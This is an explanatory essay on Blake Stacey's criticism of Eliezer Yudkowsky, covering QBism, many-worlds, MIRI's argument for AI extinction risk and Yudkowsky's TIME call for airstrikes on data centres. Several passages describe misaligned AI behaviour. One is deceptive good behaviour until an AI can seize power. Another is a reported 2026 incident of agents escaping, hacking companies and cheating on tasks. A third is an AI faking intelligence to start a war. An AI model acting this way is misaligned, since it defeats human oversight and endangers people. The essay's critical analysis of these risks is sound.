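# Blake C. Stacey's criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky and of AI doom claims

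## Stacey, Yudkowsky and the argument they disagree about

Blake C. Stacey is a physicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston and a critic of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky defends the AI doom claim, which holds that superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at every kind of thinking that matters, would probably kill all humans if anyone built it with present methods. Stacey objects that Yudkowsky claims an authority he has not earned and that his position led him to call for force in a 2023 article for TIME magazine. Stacey also objects that the position belongs to TESCREAL, an acronym critics use for a group of futurist movements.

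### Stacey's work and where he writes

Stacey works in quantum information, the study of how quantum systems store and process information, where his main subject is an interpretation of quantum mechanics called QBism. In *Measured responses to quantum Bayesianism*, a letter to the magazine Physics Today written from Brandeis University, Stacey (2012) argued that QBism had dissolved old philosophical puzzles and had also led to better techniques for working out an unknown quantum state from measurements. He has since developed the view in Boston with the physicist Christopher Fuchs.

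Quantum theory assigns each physical system a quantum state, a mathematical object that physicists use to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. QBism treats the state as a record of what one agent expects to experience on acting upon the system, whereas many interpretations treat it as part of the world. Fuchs and Stacey write in *QBism, Polishing Some Points* (2025) that the state would "go poof" along with the agent. Two physicists may therefore assign different states to the same particle, but both must meet the same standard of consistency. Once a physicist has settled what she expects of a particle's spin along three perpendicular directions, those expectations determine what she should expect along any fourth. If the resulting figure seems absurd to her, she has to revise the first three.

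Part of the technical programme is to rewrite quantum theory using only probabilities. In *Ideas Abandoned en Route to QBism*, Stacey (2019) works through the simplest quantum system, the qubit. An agent assigns probability p(i) to result i of a standard measurement with four possible results, and probability r(j|i) to result j of some other measurement, given that she made the standard one first and got i. If she makes the standard measurement first, then by ordinary probability theory her probability for j is the sum, over the four results, of p(i) × r(j|i). If she skips it, quantum theory gives the sum of [3p(i) − ½] × r(j|i) instead. QBists read the difference between the two sums as what quantum physics adds to the ordinary rules for consistent betting.

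The many-worlds interpretation, a rival to QBism, holds that every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. Fuchs and Stacey (2016), in *QBism*, complain that this picture leaves no place for probabilities, and that attempts to derive the quantum probability rule from it may have brought back as much vagueness as they removed. Yudkowsky favours many-worlds in his writing on physics, so Stacey criticises him on that subject as a specialist. Stacey comments on AI as a scientifically trained outsider, since his research papers concern quantum theory.

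The comments appear on Stacey's personal blog, Sunclipse, on social media and on awful.systems, a discussion site where he is a moderator. The site hosts a branch of SneerClub, a forum for mocking the rationalist community, which grew around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong. It also hosts TechTakes, a forum for ridiculing the technology industry, with the description "This is not debate club. Unless it's amusing debate." A weekly TechTakes thread collects sneers that users think are too slight for a separate post.

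Most of what Stacey has written about Yudkowsky and his followers is a few sentences long, usually a joke, and meant for readers who already agree, but some of the posts contain real arguments. In one thread he took up a LessWrong member's attempt to explain why a gas expands using only information theory. The member reasoned that if we connect a full box to an empty one and forget where the particles are, we should expect to find half of them in each. Stacey correctly objected that this assumes the gas spreads at all. By the same logic, he wrote, forgetting which of two bottles holds vodka and which holds orange juice would mix a cocktail. Further down he ridiculed the same member's formula for the entropy of a uniform distribution because it gives negative values. But as another participant pointed out, the formula holds for a version of entropy defined for continuous quantities. Negative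 values are normal for that version.

That thread is a fair guide to how far readers can rely on the posts. Stacey wrote them quickly, with no editor and no duty to answer the best version of the other side, so a mistake in one is weak evidence about his considered view. He may also have replies to arguments for the AI doom claim that he doesn't address. But a reader who wants a detailed case against the claim will seldom find one in a mocking post.

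### Yudkowsky and LessWrong

Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to *Eliezer Yudkowsky* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He never attended college, according to Scientific American's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He made his name by blogging, starting on Overcoming Bias. He later founded LessWrong, which the wiki biography *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes as an offshoot of that blog. His essays on reasoning, science and AI, written mostly from 2006 to 2009 and known as the Sequences, gave the rationalist community its shared vocabulary. The chronological list in LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong/Article summaries* opens with a 2006 essay that presents rationality as a martial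 art of the mind that a person can train.

Yudkowsky has argued for almost two decades that superhuman AI would be fatal, as The Argument notes in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, its review of the book he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. Two months later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people worried about AI have no standard argument that an opponent can answer, though they do have a central figure in Yudkowsky. That helps explain why so much criticism of the AI doom claim is directed at him.

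### The AI doom claim in five premises

MIRI's *The Problem* is the closest thing to a short official statement of the argument. The institute published it on its website in February 2025, and a LessWrong version, *The problem* (2025), followed in August. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90 per cent if governments take no aggressive action soon. Their case has five premises.

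1. There is no ceiling at human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, while the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. MIRI also expects AI to speed up AI research, which would shorten any stay at the human level.

2. Superintelligence will pursue goals. To finish a long task in a world full of surprises, a system has to foresee obstacles and keep going in spite of them, and MIRI holds that doing this is essentially what pursuing a goal means. The chess program Stockfish already does it on a board, without desires or feelings.

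3. The goals will be wrong. Developers do not write a modern AI's goals into it; they run a training process that rewards outward behaviour, and they cannot check what the process has produced inside. MIRI's analogy is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced creatures that crave sugar and fat, to the point of inventing junk food.

4. Wrong goals are lethal. More resources and fewer rivals help with almost any goal, and humans use resources and could build a competing AI. MIRI imagines, as a minimum, a nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than people do, which comes to about two hundred years of thought a week.

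5. Only strong policy can prevent it. Whoever builds a superintelligence loses control of it, so one careful developer gives no protection against a careless one. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, and as a first step an "off switch": governments would track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to monitored sites, so that they could shut it down.

MIRI's first four premises describe the danger and the fifth proposes a halt as the remedy, so someone can accept the danger and still reject a halt. If any of the first four is false, extinction will not happen by this route, so anyone who gives all four together a probability above 90 per cent must give each one at least that much. On the account of probability that QBism adopts, such a figure expresses how firmly MIRI's leaders believe something, not a quantity they have measured.

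The third premise is the most important because it concerns alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI divides this into outer alignment, choosing a goal that stays safe when a very capable system pursues it to the limit, and inner alignment, getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic difficulty, because training shapes what a system does without settling why it does it. It compares this to a trainer who has taught a tiger not to eat her but has not made it care whether she lives. MIRI adds that developers normally improve an AI by correcting it after it fails, which stops working once a failure can kill everyone, so the solution would have to succeed on what MIRI calls the first critical try.

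In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post marking the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents inside OpenAI broke loose in May 2026, soon reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. They describe swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents support the premises about goals, since systems well short of superintelligence pursued ends that their makers had not authorised. They provide much less evidence about lethality, which depends on an AI strong enough to defeat every attempt to stop it.

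### Three kinds of objection

Critics can attack one of the premises, the authority of the person who asserts them, or the movement he comes from. These attacks need different evidence, and the success of one does not mean the others succeed.

In the comments under the LessWrong version of *The Problem*, one commenter attacked a premise of the argument. MIRI had written that AI far outstrips any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. The commenter replied that this is false of chess, Go, essay writing and programming, where machines took years to get from first competence to mastery. A defender admitted the exaggeration and suggested saying instead that humans become unable to compete within a handful of years. The critic answered that this changes the argument, because if AIs of roughly human ability exist for several years before superintelligence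 arrives, people can study them and put them to work on safety. The critic thought a three-year window of that kind would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

MIRI's side replied with a story about a dragon. However slowly the dragon grows, its keepers have only ever handled an animal too small to burn the city, and when it becomes strong enough to do so, everything they learned has to carry over at once. An opponent countered that lessons often do carry over, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The opponent is right that a new situation does not by itself make failure probable, so MIRI needs to show which differences between a weak AI and a strong one would break the safeguards. Its best candidate is deception, because an AI that means to seize power has reason to behave well until it can. The same opponent agreed that good behaviour from a system without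 power is poor evidence of how it will act once it has some.

Yudkowsky's lack of a degree has no bearing on claims anyone can check, such as how fast transistors switch. It matters more where MIRI asks for trust. MIRI cites its own two decades of technical study to support its view that developers are nowhere near being able to give an AI lasting good goals, and a reader who cannot judge the research directly has good reason to ask what it produced. MIRI also relies on other people's standing, citing a public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, who by MIRI's count are the three most cited living scientists in the field. Discrediting Yudkowsky does not discredit their opinion, but the statement they signed is far weaker than his position, since it calls the risk a global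 priority without saying that extinction is the likely outcome.

A hostile review of the book in the New Statesman (2025) is an example of an attack on the movement. The reviewer lists Yudkowsky's admirers and backers, including the investor Peter Thiel, an early funder of MIRI, and remarks that "The worst people in the world already admire this guy". Such connections may explain how an idea attracted money and an audience, but they count against a premise only if the critic can explain how the money or the associates distorted the reasoning behind it.

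Stacey writes mostly about authority and the movement. In the thread about gases, right after his remark on entropy, he wrote of LessWrong's members that "These people just don't know any math and never call each other out". He is accusing them of incompetence and of failing to check each other's work. Nothing he posted in the thread addresses any of MIRI's five premises. If he is right on both counts, readers should discount what Yudkowsky and MIRI ask them to take on trust, above all their judgement of how hard alignment is.

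## The charge of pseudo-expertise

In spring 2025, participants on awful.systems were discussing how to explain the rationalist community to ordinary people. One of them expected future historians to rely more on Ray Kurzweil than on Yudkowsky, because Kurzweil was better organised and had professional publishers. Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularised the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will surpass ours and transform civilisation. Stacey replied that the two men had promoted the idea differently. As he remembered *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil reported what scientists said and then argued that it implied the Singularity. Yudkowsky's message, in Stacey's paraphrase, was "The scientists are insufficiently Rational to accept the truth, so listen to me instead." Stacey added that Yudkowsky offered rationality as self-help, and that the volume of his writing helped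 to set its readers apart as an elect.

This is a charge of pseudo-expertise, meaning authority claimed on a subject without the training or tested results that would support it. Stacey has not set it out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Yudkowsky tells readers that scientists miss important truths because they reason badly.
2. He asks readers to rely on his reasoning instead.
3. He lacks the training or tested results that would justify relying on it.
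4. Readers should therefore not take his word on questions they cannot check, including how dangerous AI is.

Stacey's other remarks on Yudkowsky's competence add little. In 2024, posting as blakestacey, he quoted Ben Goertzel, a former director of research at MIRI, who had compared Yudkowsky with Christopher Langan, who has his own theory of the universe. Goertzel described both as high-IQ mavericks who had avoided academia and filled their work with private vocabulary. Stacey was mainly mocking Goertzel, whose praise of Langan's style as "very clear and elegant" he placed next to an impenetrable sentence of Langan's about "conspansion". The comparison is unflattering to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't identify anything he got wrong.

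Physics is a better test of the charge because Stacey works in the field, Yudkowsky has written about it at length, and readers can check some of what Yudkowsky wrote with school arithmetic.

### Many-worlds and the physicists

Yudkowsky's essays on quantum mechanics are part of the Sequences. According to *Quantum Physics*, LessWrong's introduction to the essays, they are meant to clear up old confusions about the subject and teach rationality along the way. If a clear-thinking amateur can settle a question that divides physicists, readers have some reason to trust his methods on other subjects.

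Yudkowsky claims to settle whether the many-worlds interpretation is true. In *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* (2008), he starts from the fact that a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as passing through a mirror and bouncing off it. No experiment has found a size at which the quantum laws stop working. If they apply to a cat and to the person looking at it, the person also ends up in a combination, in which one version sees a live cat and the other sees a dead one. The two versions then have practically no effect on each other. He concludes that the extra worlds follow from laws physicists already accept, and that getting rid of them would take an additional law.

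Many physicists reject the extra worlds as needless, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simpler theory. Yudkowsky answers that the razor, properly stated in terms of probability, penalises complicated laws, not large numbers of things. He also argues from relativity. When two distant people measure a pair of entangled photons, their results match in a way that nothing fixed in advance could explain. He thinks that if each measurement had one outcome for the whole universe, some influence would have to travel between them faster than light.

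Yudkowsky concludes that "Many-worlds wins outright given our current state of evidence" and that no rational controversy remains. He attributes the continuing disagreement to historical accident and to academic physicists who lack a mathematical grasp of Occam's razor. Stacey's paraphrase is therefore fair about what Yudkowsky thinks of scientists. The phrase "listen to me instead" is less fair, because Yudkowsky warns readers in his guide to the essays, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, that physicists do not universally accept his view. However, he also says there that he will hold back the rival views at first because he thinks they cause confusion.

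Yudkowsky is right about Occam's razor, and many-worlds is a respectable position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) credits it with removing randomness and action at a distance from physics. But it still has critics, including Philip Ball, who calls it incoherent in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation Has Many Problems*. Yudkowsky also admits to a large gap. Physicists use the Born rule to get probabilities from quantum theory, and he knows of no reason why that rule should hold if every outcome happens. Counting observers would make the odds fifty-fifty in every experiment with two outcomes, which doesn't match real experiments. Since correct probabilities are the main reason to believe quantum theory, a version that has yet to explain them has not been shown to be conclusively better than its rivals.

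Yudkowsky is also too quick to dismiss views, such as QBism, on which the quantum state does not describe the world. He calls them a bluff. For a QBist, measuring one photon changes what the physicist expects to find out about the other, so nothing has to travel between them. Yudkowsky objects that equations describing nothing real could not predict so well. That is a serious challenge, but someone who thinks QBists can meet it has not made an error in probability theory.

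### How binding is Bayes' rule?

Yudkowsky's certainty depends on his view that the laws of probability leave no flexibility in the best guess given the evidence. "The laws of probability theory are laws, not suggestions", he writes. The most important of these laws in his writing is Bayes' rule, which specifies how a reasoner should change her beliefs when she gets new evidence.

Stacey (2022) takes a more relaxed view in *The Status of the Bayes Rule in QBism*. Suppose that on Sunday Alice decides how likely event F is on Tuesday if event E happens on Monday. If E then happens, she follows Bayes' rule by adopting the conditional probability she set on Sunday as her new probability for F. Stacey calls this a natural and often justifiable choice, but he denies that she is obliged to make it. Something calamitous may have happened along with E and led her to rethink much more than F. On his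 account, the rules of probability require her beliefs to fit together at any one time, but saying how she should change them from one day to the next takes extra assumptions. He adds that the Bayes rule was always marginal to the work on QBism and has become more so.

People don't assign probabilities to every calamity beforehand, though a defender of Yudkowsky could answer that an ideal reasoner would have done so and would never need to start again. Even two people who follow Bayes' rule can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they started from different beliefs. Yudkowsky therefore needs a fixed starting point as well as the rule, and he gets it from his formal version of Occam's razor.

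Stacey's paper mentions neither Yudkowsky nor AI, so its bearing on AI risk is an inference rather than his own claim. If he is right, the laws of probability alone cannot establish MIRI's figure of more than 90 per cent for human extinction, or anyone else's figure of 1 per cent. Either figure has to be supported by arguments for its separate premises.

### The half-silvered mirror

Yudkowsky's April 2008 essay *Configurations and Amplitude* introduces quantum mechanics with a half-silvered mirror, which lets half the light through and deflects the other half at a right angle. Quantum theory assigns each route a number called an amplitude, and the square of its size gives the probability of finding the photon there. Yudkowsky's rule is to multiply the incoming amplitude by 1 if the photon goes straight and by i, the square root of −1, if the mirror deflects it.

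For a starting amplitude of 1, Yudkowsky's rule gives outgoing amplitudes of 1 and i, each with a squared size of 1. As probabilities these would add up to 2, which is impossible for a single photon. The correct rule also multiplies both amplitudes by 1/√2, as the professor does in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on similar equipment, so each squared size is ½. Yudkowsky still predicts the right result because he uses only the ratio between the squared sizes, which is 1 to 1 in both cases.

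In October 2023 a computational physicist posted a corrected lesson on LessWrong and thanked Stacey for looking it over. Earlier complaints had mostly been about the factor of i, and an editor's note under Yudkowsky's essay says that a standard mirror would multiply by −1. The physicist considered this a minor matter, since someone could build a mirror that multiplies by i. He objected instead to the missing factor of 1/√2. Omitting it does no harm if every route passes through the same number of half-silvered mirrors, but gives wrong answers otherwise.

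This is easy to see in Yudkowsky's larger experiment. One half-silvered mirror splits the light, two ordinary mirrors steer both beams to a second half-silvered mirror, and a detector sits on each side of that second mirror. With both routes open, the amplitudes cancel at detector 1 and add up at detector 2. The last column of figures under each rule below is for light that never reaches the second half-silvered mirror.

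| Set-up | Yudkowsky's rule: detector 1, detector 2, elsewhere | Correct rule: detector 1, detector 2, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One half-silvered mirror | 50%, 50%, none | 50%, 50%, none |
| Two, with both routes open | 0%, 100%, none | 0%, 100%, none |
| Two, with a third detector blocking one route | 33%, 33%, 33% | 25%, 25%, 50% |
| Two, with one ordinary mirror swapped for a half-silvered one | 0%, 80%, 20% | 2%, 73%, 25% |

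The physicist also made a mistake. He calculated that, for the swapped mirror, Yudkowsky's rule would send half the photons to a detector and half into space. But two amplitudes of 1 add to 2 at that detector, and the square of 2 is 4, so the split is 80 to 20. Yudkowsky's rule is still wrong, but Stacey missed the physicist's mistake. In another thread, a poster mocking the rationalists ridiculed Yudkowsky for multiplying by i, which is defensible, and overlooked the factor that was missing. Mistakes of this size are common, and a single one is poor evidence that someone is a fraud.

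Yudkowsky had said at the time that he wasn't writing a textbook and only wanted intelligent non-physicists to stop being confused. One defender predicted that he would have remembered the factor whenever it affected an answer, which is plausible. It is harder to excuse how long the error lasted, since a reader had pointed out the missing constraint more than ten years before the 2023 correction. A referee would probably have caught the problem quickly. In a comment that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), Yudkowsky explained that he was mostly relying on the fact that no expert acquaintance, and none of several thousand readers, had told him his physics was wrong.

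LessWrong's members welcomed the correction, which scored 117 points. Several people with physics doctorates have also said on the site that the textbook material in the essays is mostly sound, and some of them object only when Yudkowsky starts campaigning for many-worlds. This evidence suggests that he knew a fair amount of physics but was much too sure of the conclusions he drew from it.

### General relativity from a falling apple

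In his short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky applied the same confidence to AI. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. This matters to the AI doom claim because an AI that can work out the world from a few pictures hardly needs experiments, which take time and are easier for people to notice.

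The physicist who corrected the mirror essay had already replied to this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side don't visibly move closer together, which seems to contradict this. The attraction between two small apples half a metre apart is under three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To arrive at Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that an object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture was out of shot. It would be simpler to suppose that things just accelerate downwards, or that the camera is on a spaceship. Astronomers needed precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the sun to tell Einstein's theory from Newton's. The physicist also admitted that his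 sample pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics made without using either theory of gravity.

One commenter replied that a superintelligence might find general relativity just as simple as Newton's theory. Its central equation is short, even though solving it takes a great deal of work, and a mind that had spent ages on mathematics beforehand could already have it. On this argument, Yudkowsky's sentence holds as written, but an AI that had already listed every simple theory would have general relativity on the list before it saw the apple, so it would learn very little from the apple. To build anything, it would have to know which theory on the list is true, and the physicist is right that it would need suitable observations for that.

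He did not claim that this makes AI safe, and he conceded that no real system would have so little data. Today's models learn from huge amounts of human writing, which includes the results of centuries of experiments, so the apple story is poor evidence about them either way.

### From physics to forecasts

In physics, Yudkowsky tends to reach a firm verdict on a disputed question, attribute the disagreement to other people's bad reasoning, and have few outsiders check the result. He might do the same with AI, but the mirror and apple examples don't show whether an AI trained with present methods would have dangerous goals.

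Topher Hallquist, a blogger, attacked this habit in an article accusing LessWrong of "crackpot tendencies". Yudkowsky had argued that the rules of science are not the ones an ideal reasoner would follow. Hallquist answered that people are not ideal reasoners, and that dropping the rules because an ideal reasoner wouldn't follow them would be like calling for anarchy because we wouldn't need the police if Superman existed. Finding fault with experts is of little use without a better way of getting answers, and finding a better way usually means becoming an expert first.

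In a post written in reply, Alexander agreed that Yudkowsky is often overconfident, and said he had told Yudkowsky so, but rejected the rest of the criticism. He argued that Yudkowsky is no more certain of many-worlds than David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing at Oxford, and that Yudkowsky had told readers to look at a textbook or ask a physicist they trusted. Hallquist had also described Yudkowsky as sure that cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, would work. Alexander went back to Yudkowsky's writing and put the estimate it implied nearer to 6 per cent than to 100.

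Alexander mainly argues that Yudkowsky wants to add to science, not replace it. His example is a well-conducted analysis of many experiments that found strong statistical evidence for psychic powers. By the usual standards, it should have persuaded people. Scientists rightly disbelieve it because psychic powers were so improbable to begin with, and Yudkowsky recommends weighing evidence against prior improbability in this way.

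This is a good answer to the accusation that Yudkowsky is against science, but it gives less support to his authority. Nearly every scientist shares the prior judgement in the psychic case, whereas on many-worlds Yudkowsky uses his own prior judgement to overrule specialists who disagree. Hallquist's demand for evidence that the method works better in such cases still stands, and Alexander himself claims only that the community has some "tiny preliminary seeds" of an art of clear thinking.

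Yudkowsky's past predictions about technology are more relevant to AI than his physics is. A post on the EA Forum used them to argue that his estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers. Its writer acknowledged that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone and had developed many of the first arguments. But as a young man he had also thought nanotechnology, or molecular-scale engineering, would probably kill everyone within about a decade. The writer saw the same tendency toward dramatic, confident predictions later in his career.

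One critic of the post replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have mostly avoided making big claims. On this view, deferring to someone is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, and effective altruists had spent a decade moving towards Yudkowsky's. The post's writer answered that having original ideas and putting accurate probabilities on them are different skills. The first person to take an idea seriously may be too attached to it to judge it well, and it matters a great deal whether the risk is 5 per cent or 99.

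After the discussion the writer conceded that he had used the first examples that came to mind, and that they did not fully support his conclusion about deference. He stood by the charge of overconfidence. The selection is a weakness, because a list of failures does not show how often Yudkowsky was right. But the failed nanotechnology forecast closely resembles the one Yudkowsky now makes about AI. The fact that effective altruists have moved towards his views is a weak defence, because the complaint was that they had been deferring to him.

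The physics essays and the debate about deference support the same conclusion. Yudkowsky warned early about a danger that researchers outside the rationalist community now warn about too, which is a reason to examine his arguments. But his record gives people who cannot follow those arguments much less reason to accept his probability of disaster, and Stacey's charge holds up on that point. His record is not evidence that the danger is small. People who confidently dismiss the danger have no better credentials than he does, because claims about superintelligence have not been tested.

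## The TIME op-ed and the use of force

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an op-ed in which Yudkowsky asked governments to halt the development of advanced AI and to be ready to bomb data centres that defied the ban. He was now using his confidence about extinction to argue for military action. Stacey is not known to have commented on the op-ed, so the objections to it come from other critics.

Three years later, Stacey again dismissed Yudkowsky's claim to expertise, this time without reference to airstrikes. In April 2026, replying to YourNetworkIsHaunted (2026) on awful.systems, he listed his complaints about a New Yorker profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The magazine had written that researchers usually expect a powerful AI to win a contest of wills with a human. Stacey asked which researchers it meant and added, "Hint: Eliezer Yudkowsky is not a researcher."

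### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. He thought the pause was better than nothing but did not sign the letter, because he believed that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years.

In his TIME op-ed, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wanted states to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training, and to track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing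 to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

The op-ed, which TIME titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, drew a quick reaction. According to one participant in an EA Forum discussion, it came up at a White House press briefing. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* described the United States or China bombing a data centre inside the other and said that this "would start a war, full stop". The headline is close to what Yudkowsky wrote but omits his reason, that he expects extinction otherwise. Vice's scenario also differs from his, since he wanted both countries on the same side of the agreement.

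### The reply about treaties

Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter over the next two days. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had only been honest about the force his proposed law would require. In his view, people who call for a law are not calling for violence in the ordinary sense. He also denied having proposed a nuclear attack. He said he had meant that a country might retaliate with nuclear weapons after losing a data centre to a conventional strike, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the threat stated clearly in advance because unclear threats have helped to start wars.

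The op-ed supports Yudkowsky on both points. He addresses governments throughout and never suggests that private individuals should attack anything. The only strike he describes is an airstrike on a data centre, so reports that he wanted to "nuke" data centres are wrong.

But his reply deals less well with countries that never signed. One reader, commenting on a copy of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the EA Forum, objected that no known treaty authorises force against an outsider unless the outsider attacks first. Yudkowsky had conceded that such a threat would be extraordinary, and had cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. The reader thought Israel had been right to bomb it, but pointed out that the raid broke international law and that no treaty had authorised it. Even when experts feared that nuclear weapons would spread much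 further than they did, governments never agreed to bomb any country they suspected of having a reactor. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The comparison with ordinary law therefore holds only for countries that have signed the agreement, and the countries most likely to face a strike are those that haven't. A citizen who dislikes a tax still lives under a government with recognised authority to collect it, but a country that has refused to sign has given nobody such authority over it. For that country, the proposal amounts to a threat of war by a coalition. The threat might still be justified, but not on the grounds that it is law enforcement.

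The threat might also fail. In *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, titotal (2023) imagined China threatening to bomb Silicon Valley's data centres unless the United States dismantled OpenAI within six months. titotal put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1 per cent. American leaders would suspect a bluff, expect more ultimatums if they gave in, and probably speed up their AI work and hide it. That estimate does not apply to Yudkowsky's plan, because a joint warning from China and the United States to a third country would be much harder to ignore. But titotal is right that a nuclear-armed country could still refuse, and the coalition would then have to back down or risk nuclear war.

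### How likely would extinction have to be?

Whether the risk is worth running depends partly on the probability of extinction, and this is where the charge of pseudo-expertise matters. Let p be the chance that AI causes extinction if nobody enforces a ban, r the share of that chance that enforcement removes, and q the chance of nuclear war that enforcement adds. If we count only expected deaths, force is the better choice when

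p × r × (deaths from extinction) > q × (deaths from nuclear war).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that enforcement would halve the risk of extinction (r = 0.5) and add 5 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war (q = 0.05). Suppose also that extinction would kill 8 billion people and the war 2 billion. The expected deaths from war are then 0.05 × 2 billion, or 100 million. Enforcement would prevent an expected p × 4 billion deaths from extinction, which is more than 100 million if p is above 2.5 per cent.

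The threshold changes a great deal with the other two numbers, which are also invented:

| Share of extinction risk removed (r) | Added chance of nuclear war (q) | Force is favoured if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 100%, so never |

In the first row, someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5 per cent reaches the same verdict as MIRI's leaders, who put it above 90, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent reaches the opposite one. So a reader who distrusts Yudkowsky's estimate would still need grounds for thinking that p is below the threshold to reject his policy.

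Yudkowsky's lack of expertise matters more for r and q, which depend on how governments respond to threats, how well spies can find hidden computers and how wars escalate. He has thought about AI for decades, but that doesn't make him an authority on military strategy, and he estimated neither number in the op-ed. The values in the last row of the table would not favour force even if extinction were certain.

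titotal gave reasons for expecting a low r and a high q. A world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could also impose sanctions on a country that broke the ban, cut off its supply of chips, and spend billions or even trillions on alignment. Airstrikes should get credit only for the risk they remove beyond what those measures would remove. An AI that wanted to destroy humanity might also plant false evidence of a secret data centre in order to start a war. This last danger would exist only if a scheming AI had already got loose, but false intelligence could come from people too.

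A count of expected deaths also leaves out moral questions. titotal's example was a small country, such as Uganda, that builds an AI to look for a cure for a local disease and is bombed under a treaty it never signed. Counting future people creates a different problem. If extinction would prevent 8 trillion future lives and the war would prevent none, the threshold in the first row drops to 0.0025 per cent, and almost any suspicion about AI would justify risking a war. That is a good reason not to decide the matter by this calculation alone.

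### The book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares kept the call for airstrikes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and added a specific hardware limit to the ban. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, and they want states to bomb unregistered data centres even if this risks nuclear war. Eight GPUs is about what a single server holds. A limit that low makes some sense if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous AI needs. But inspectors would also have to monitor universities and small companies, which would lead to more disputes about who is breaking the rules.

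The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* wanted an effective warning about AI and thought the book's style made it less effective. He complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had described their policies in the most shocking way possible, when they could have noted that military force implicitly backs all international agreements. That wording would make the proposal sound more ordinary than it is. Many treaties rely on economic sanctions, or on each side's expectation that if it cheats, the other will too. Yudkowsky and Soares want something more drastic, and it is better that they say so.

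On 13 April 2026 Yudkowsky published a longer defence, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Like MIRI's "off switch", the draft treaty he describes would confine advanced AI to monitored sites, in this case under international supervision. He says that lawful force in a well-run state comes from a few known sources, and that people can avoid it by following rules they can learn. His example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he argues, the United States and China should warn it to shut the centre down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept that risk.

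This is a better answer about non-signatories than the one he gave in 2023, because North Korea would know how to avoid the strike whether or not it had signed anything. However, a predictable threat can still be unjust, as he himself says of bad laws. One reader also denied that predictable force belongs especially to states. The reader argued that Parliament used force legitimately against Charles I in the English Civil War because it was defending rules that the king had broken.

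Critics often say that a ban on superintelligence would need a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky points out that people once said the same about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, yet they have spread much more slowly than pessimists feared, without a world government. The precedent shows that rival powers can cooperate against a shared danger, but North Korea still got nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would have to work much better, because Yudkowsky thinks the world could not survive even one superintelligence, whereas it can survive one more nuclear power.

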